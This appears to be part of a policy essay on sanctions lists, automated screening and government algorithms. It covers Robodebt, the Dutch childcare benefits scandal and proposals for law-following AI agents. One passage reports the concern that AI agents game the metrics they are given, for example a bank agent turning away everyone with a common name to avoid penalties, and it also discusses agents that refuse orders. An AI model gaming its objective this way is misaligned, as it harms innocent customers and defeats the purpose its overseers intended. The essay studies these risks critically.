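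Official lists can preserve errors in the same way. The FBI put Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian former student at Stanford, on the No-Fly List by mistake. In January 2014, after more than eight years of litigation, she became the first person to successfully challenge a No-Fly listing. She still could not return to the United States, because the State Department had copied the entry into its own visa list. Only the State Department could remove that copy, which contained her name and a refusal code but not the underlying information.

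De Goede and Sullivan conclude that ordinary court review is poorly suited to this system because it is designed for one decision made by one authority. They also argue that lists make political choices look technical, so experts debate how to apply a list rather than whether governments should freeze people's money before proving anything against them.

One reply is that lawsuits such as Kadi's have changed the system by forcing the EU to support its allegations and helping to bring about the UN Ombudsperson. De Goede and Sullivan accept that litigation can bring redress, but say it can also strengthen the practice it challenges. When courts objected to secret reasons, the UN began publishing short summaries of them and kept freezing assets preemptively. A better procedure may get many people off the list and also make it easier to defend listing others.

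Sullivan's work suggests why predictive AI might appeal to those who write sanctions lists. *Global Listing Technologies and the Politics of Expertise* (Sullivan, 2020) is about a small team of experts who help administer a UN list aimed at "global terrorism," a term international law has not defined. His earlier doctoral thesis, *The Law of the List* (2017), argues that listing turns an uncertain future threat into something the law can act on now. A risk score would do the same, but an agency could change it every day without publishing anything, while a sanctions entry at least has a public text that its target can dispute.

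### Reluctant enforcers and simple software

*The chain of security* (de Goede, 2017) also traces one payment through the system. In May 2014, a 28-year-old Dutch man sent €326 through Western Union to middlemen in Turkey, who gave it to his brother, an Islamic State fighter. Western Union reported the transfer to the Dutch financial intelligence unit. The information then went to the fraud police, and the payment became part of the evidence that convicted the sender of financing terrorism.

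At each step the same €326 transfer was reinterpreted, first as routine, then as unusual, and finally as evidence of a crime. De Goede argues that each organization adds a judgment, and that banks make theirs reluctantly because policing customers conflicts with profit and confidentiality. This chain led to a court, where the man could answer the accusation, but a dispute over a frozen account may never reach one.

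The sociologist Anthony Amicelle cautions against exaggerating the technology. In *Financial crime and surveillance*, he describes banks as informants for the state but calls the monitoring programs "quite basic if-then commands" and says analysts check the alerts before deciding. *Big data surveillance across fields*, based on his fieldwork at a large North American bank, finds that the results are as far from crime-fighting ambitions as from dystopian fears.

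Amicelle studied transaction monitoring rather than name screening, and his findings predate the language models that now review some alerts. His work is a good reason not to treat past automated systems as examples of powerful AI, but even a very simple rule can do a great deal of harm.

### When human oversight makes a bad system acceptable

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) surveyed 41 laws, proposals and other policy documents that called for people to oversee government algorithms. He argues that most research suggests people cannot reliably do the oversight these policies expect, and that the promise of oversight lets agencies adopt faulty tools while blaming low-level staff for the results.

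Screening only partly fits the first claim. Reviewers clear most false alerts, so they can correct a machine's common, easily checked mistakes. The experiments and enforcement cases described earlier give more reason to worry about rare errors and limited evidence.

The second claim fits better. Few people would accept a program that froze money on every alert if almost all its alerts were wrong. Human review makes that error rate tolerable, and so reduces the pressure to improve the lists or the matching.

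Green wants agencies to justify an algorithm in writing before they use it, with evidence that any human oversight works, and to obtain public approval. He does not propose removing the reviewers. His requirements would be hard to apply to sanctions, because thousands of private firms choose the software and no agency formally adopts it. A government could instead require firms to test their systems on innocent customers as well as listed ones and publish the results.

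### Power over what people can do

*The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) draws on the philosopher Seth Lazar's account of "automatic authority," in which automated systems shape what people may know and do, especially once institutions act on their output. Lazar holds that those who have such power must justify what they use it for, how they use it and what entitles them to it. Using a program that makes few errors could still be unjustified on any of these grounds.

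Legislatures authorized sanctions, which settles the question of entitlement for listed people if the listing is lawful. That authorization is a weaker justification when a customer merely has a similar name, since no legislature chose the matching threshold used to flag her.

Ji adds that research on human control of AI usually focuses on the professional who uses the system, not on the person subject to the decision. Ji is mainly concerned with choices such as careers, but the criticism also applies to sanctions screening. A bank can measure how accurately its analysts clear alerts without asking whether a blocked customer could find out which list entry she matched.

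### Australia's Robodebt

Robodebt was an Australian government program that sought repayment of welfare benefits. It compared the income people reported every two weeks with their annual income in tax records. If the two did not match and the person did not give an acceptable explanation, the program often divided the annual figure by 26 and treated the result as the person's income for each two-week period.

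Suppose a student earned A$13,000 from July to December, then lost her job and claimed benefits from January to June. She correctly reported no income while on benefits. Averaging her income over the year assigned A$500 to every fortnight, including the 13 in which she had earned nothing, so she appeared to have hidden A$6,500.

The scheme began in 2015, and the government automated much of it the next year. According to news reports from the time, interventions rose from about 20,000 a year to 20,000 a week. People had to find payslips that were sometimes years old to disprove a debt.

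Recipients, volunteers and journalists exposed the problem within months. From March 2017, Terry Carney, a member of the appeals tribunal, ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The government did not appeal. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so the rulings helped few others. In a later test case, the government reduced the claimant's debt to zero before a judge could rule on the method.

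The government conceded in another case, brought by Deanna Amato, and in November 2019 the Federal Court declared her debt invalid. A judge later found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. The government refunded payments, canceled debts and reached a settlement. In 2023 a Royal Commission, a public inquiry with legal powers, called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal." In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million.

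### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, the tax authority wrongly treated thousands of parents who received childcare benefits as fraudsters. From 2013, a risk-scoring program helped select applications for checks. The Dutch data protection authority found that the program unlawfully used Dutch or non-Dutch citizenship as a risk indicator. According to Amnesty International, the officials who reviewed high-scoring applications received no explanation of the scores.

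The program was only part of the cause. Officials also investigated whole groups of parents who used the same childcare agency. If they found a missing document or a small unpaid contribution, they often demanded a full year's benefits back, which could be tens of thousands of euros. The country's highest administrative court accepted this all-or-nothing reading of the law until October 2019.

The National Ombudsman, journalists, members of parliament, and parents and their lawyer uncovered the scandal over several years. A parliamentary inquiry called it an "unprecedented injustice" in December 2020, and the government resigned the next month. It promised victims at least €30,000 each, but many waited years for officials to assess their full losses.

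### Which screening lessons hold in these cases

| Finding from screening | Robodebt | Dutch case |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly affected people bear most of the cost | Holds | Holds |
| Correcting one case does little for others | Holds | Holds until the courts changed course |
| Reviewers need evidence that can prove the system wrong | Holds, and often no one reviewed the debt | Holds, because reviewers did not see the reasons for a score |
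| Most alerts are false because true targets are rare | Does not explain the errors | Does not explain the harshest demands |
| Fear of penalties makes private firms too cautious | Does not apply | Does not apply |

In both scandals, the agencies generally identified the right person but got the facts wrong, suspected the person unfairly or imposed an excessive penalty. Better identity matching would not have helped, and both systems would have passed a test that counted only mistaken identities. The closest parallel in sanctions is the government's mistaken listing of Alessandro Bazzoni's company.

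The two cases also weaken any explanation that rests only on misses being penalized more heavily than wrongful holds. No regulator was threatening to fine these agencies for each missed fraud, but political pressure to recover money was enough to produce similar results.

### Software that refuses unlawful orders

Some legal scholars want AI agents that obey the law even when their users tell them not to. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) defines agents as systems that can do computer-based tasks as competently as human experts. Such agents could do things that would be illegal for a person, so the paper says developers should design them to refuse. It calls agents that would serve their users regardless of the law "AI henchmen." *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) says governments should verify this obedience before they entrust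 agents with public power.

Robodebt is a good test of the idea. In 2014, before the scheme began, government lawyers advised that averaging income this way did not fit the law. An agent that applied the statute correctly might have refused to issue the debts. But ministers and senior officials defended the scheme for years, so the agent would have had to reject its own government's interpretation. A developer might reasonably hesitate to build such an agent, since it could also refuse lawful orders it had misunderstood.

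The proposal would have helped less in the Netherlands, where the highest administrative court approved the repayment demands. It would also do little for a customer whose payment is wrongly held. Sanctions law forbids paying a listed person but rarely forbids excessive caution, so an agent could comply fully with the law and still hold thousands of innocent payments.

Critics also doubt that developers can build such agents reliably. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) objects to the comparison with ordinary code because no one can reduce the behavior of deep-learning systems to fixed rules. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) warns that agents tend to game whatever developers measure. For example, a bank's agent whose only goal was to avoid sanctions penalties could succeed by turning away everyone with a common name.

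The law may need to change too. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that acts that are harmless when people do them may cause harm at an AI system's speed and scale, and that many laws depend on human concepts such as intent. Civil sanctions liability is strict, so it largely avoids the problem of intent, but the good-faith protection for banks does not. A court might have to decide whether a bank acted in good faith when its model closed an account for reasons no employee knew. Researchers' own claims for law-following AI remain modest. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026) call it "plausibly desirable" in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*.

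### AI that helps choose the targets

If governments used AI to propose sanctions targets, the defense that people write the lists would be much weaker. No official document appears to show that OFAC does this, or that BIS uses AI to choose companies for the Entity List. The best-documented example on the trade side is the US customs targeting program described earlier. Agencies keep much of this work secret, so the lack of documents is only weak evidence that they do not use AI.

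Immigration provides more evidence. Britain's Home Office used a program that sorted visa applications into red, amber and green, partly by nationality. It agreed to stop in August 2020 after campaigners challenged the program in court.

In November 2024, the Guardian reported on another Home Office program, which recommends enforcement action against migrants. Officials had to explain in writing why they rejected a recommendation but not why they accepted one. The Home Office said a person remained responsible for every decision. The extra work could discourage officials from rejecting recommendations, as in the experiment on greenhouse gas figures.

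Axios reported in March 2025 that the US State Department planned to use AI to review the social media accounts of student visa holders and find apparent supporters of Hamas. At a federal trial that July, a Homeland Security official described a related but more manual effort, in which analysts prepared reports on protesters, working largely from more than 5,000 names on the website of Canary Mission, an anonymous pro-Israel group. The testimony establishes that a private list influenced whom the government investigated, but not how much AI contributed.

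### Whether slow enforcement restrains abuse

Some people fear accurate enforcement more than inaccurate enforcement. They argue that when a government needs many people to carry out an order, it has to consider the expense, and some of those people may delay, leak or refuse. Cheap and accurate software would remove these obstacles, including when the order is abusive.

The argument about expense can be put as a formula:

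People wrongly affected = (budget / cost per case) × error rate

Suppose an agency has $10 million, each case costs $1,000, and 5% of its decisions are wrong. It can handle 10,000 cases and will harm 500 innocent people. If software cuts the cost to $10 per case and the error rate to 0.5%, the agency can handle a million cases on the same budget and will harm 5,000 innocent people, ten times as many as before despite the lower error rate.

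This happens only if the agency takes on more cases. If it still handles 10,000, the better software harms 50 people instead of 500. The outcome depends on whether the law limits the number of targets or cost was the only limit. In Robodebt, cost had been an important limit, and interventions rose about fiftyfold once automation removed it. But Robodebt was cheap without being accurate, so it supports only the part of the argument about cost.

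Delegation has already spared the government much of the expense of sanctions. Officials still have to investigate a target, but banks pay to search for the name afterward. New US listings more than tripled between 2017 and 2024. Russia's invasion of Ukraine is an obvious reason for much of that rise, so the increase is not proof that lower costs to the government led to more listings.

Refusal to obey sanctions has sometimes mattered. After the UN listed Abousfian Abdelrazik in 2006 at the request of the United States, he could not get home to Canada from Sudan. De Goede and Sullivan describe how more than 100 people openly broke the sanctions law by donating money for his flight. Canada's Federal Court later ordered the government to let him return. Software that stopped every forbidden payment would have blocked that protest.

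Accurate screening also offers no protection when a government chooses its targets badly. The Martens Centre (2025), a European policy institute, draws on de Goede's work to argue that financial controls built against al-Qaeda can now be used against anyone Washington wants to block. In August 2025, the United States sanctioned Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the International Criminal Court, over the court's arrest warrants for Israeli leaders. The companies that enforced the sanctions identified him correctly. He told Le Monde that American companies had closed his accounts and that a travel site had canceled his booking at a hotel in France.

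Mistakes can even help draw attention to a harmful program. Hundreds of thousands of ordinary Australians received Robodebt claims, and their complaints made the scheme a political issue. A perfectly accurate program that harmed only a small, unpopular group might attract much less attention.

Still, human enforcement has a poor record as a safeguard. Australian officials went ahead despite legal advice. In 2017, Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the Dutch tax authority, wrote that it had treated a group of parents wrongly and should compensate them, but her superiors did not act. Most bank employees who apply sanctions never learn enough about a target to know whether the listing is abusive, and they face legal penalties if they refuse.

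Slow enforcement also does harm now, and much of it falls on people no government meant to target. They wait while a bank looks for evidence or OFAC considers a license. Since 2024, they have also been unable to ask OFAC themselves for the simpler release meant for mistaken blocks. The wait does not make officials think harder before listing someone. And if a tired analyst clears a listed person by mistake, that person can empty the account.

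The argument for friction is therefore much stronger for choosing targets than for identifying or releasing people. A legislature could require a named official to approve each listing, make listings expire unless renewed, and make the government defend its evidence in court. Those steps would keep listing slow and laborious even if matching became cheap and nearly perfect. Faster software could then clear a customer whose birth date doesn't match the listed person's in seconds, without making it easier to add a judge to the list.
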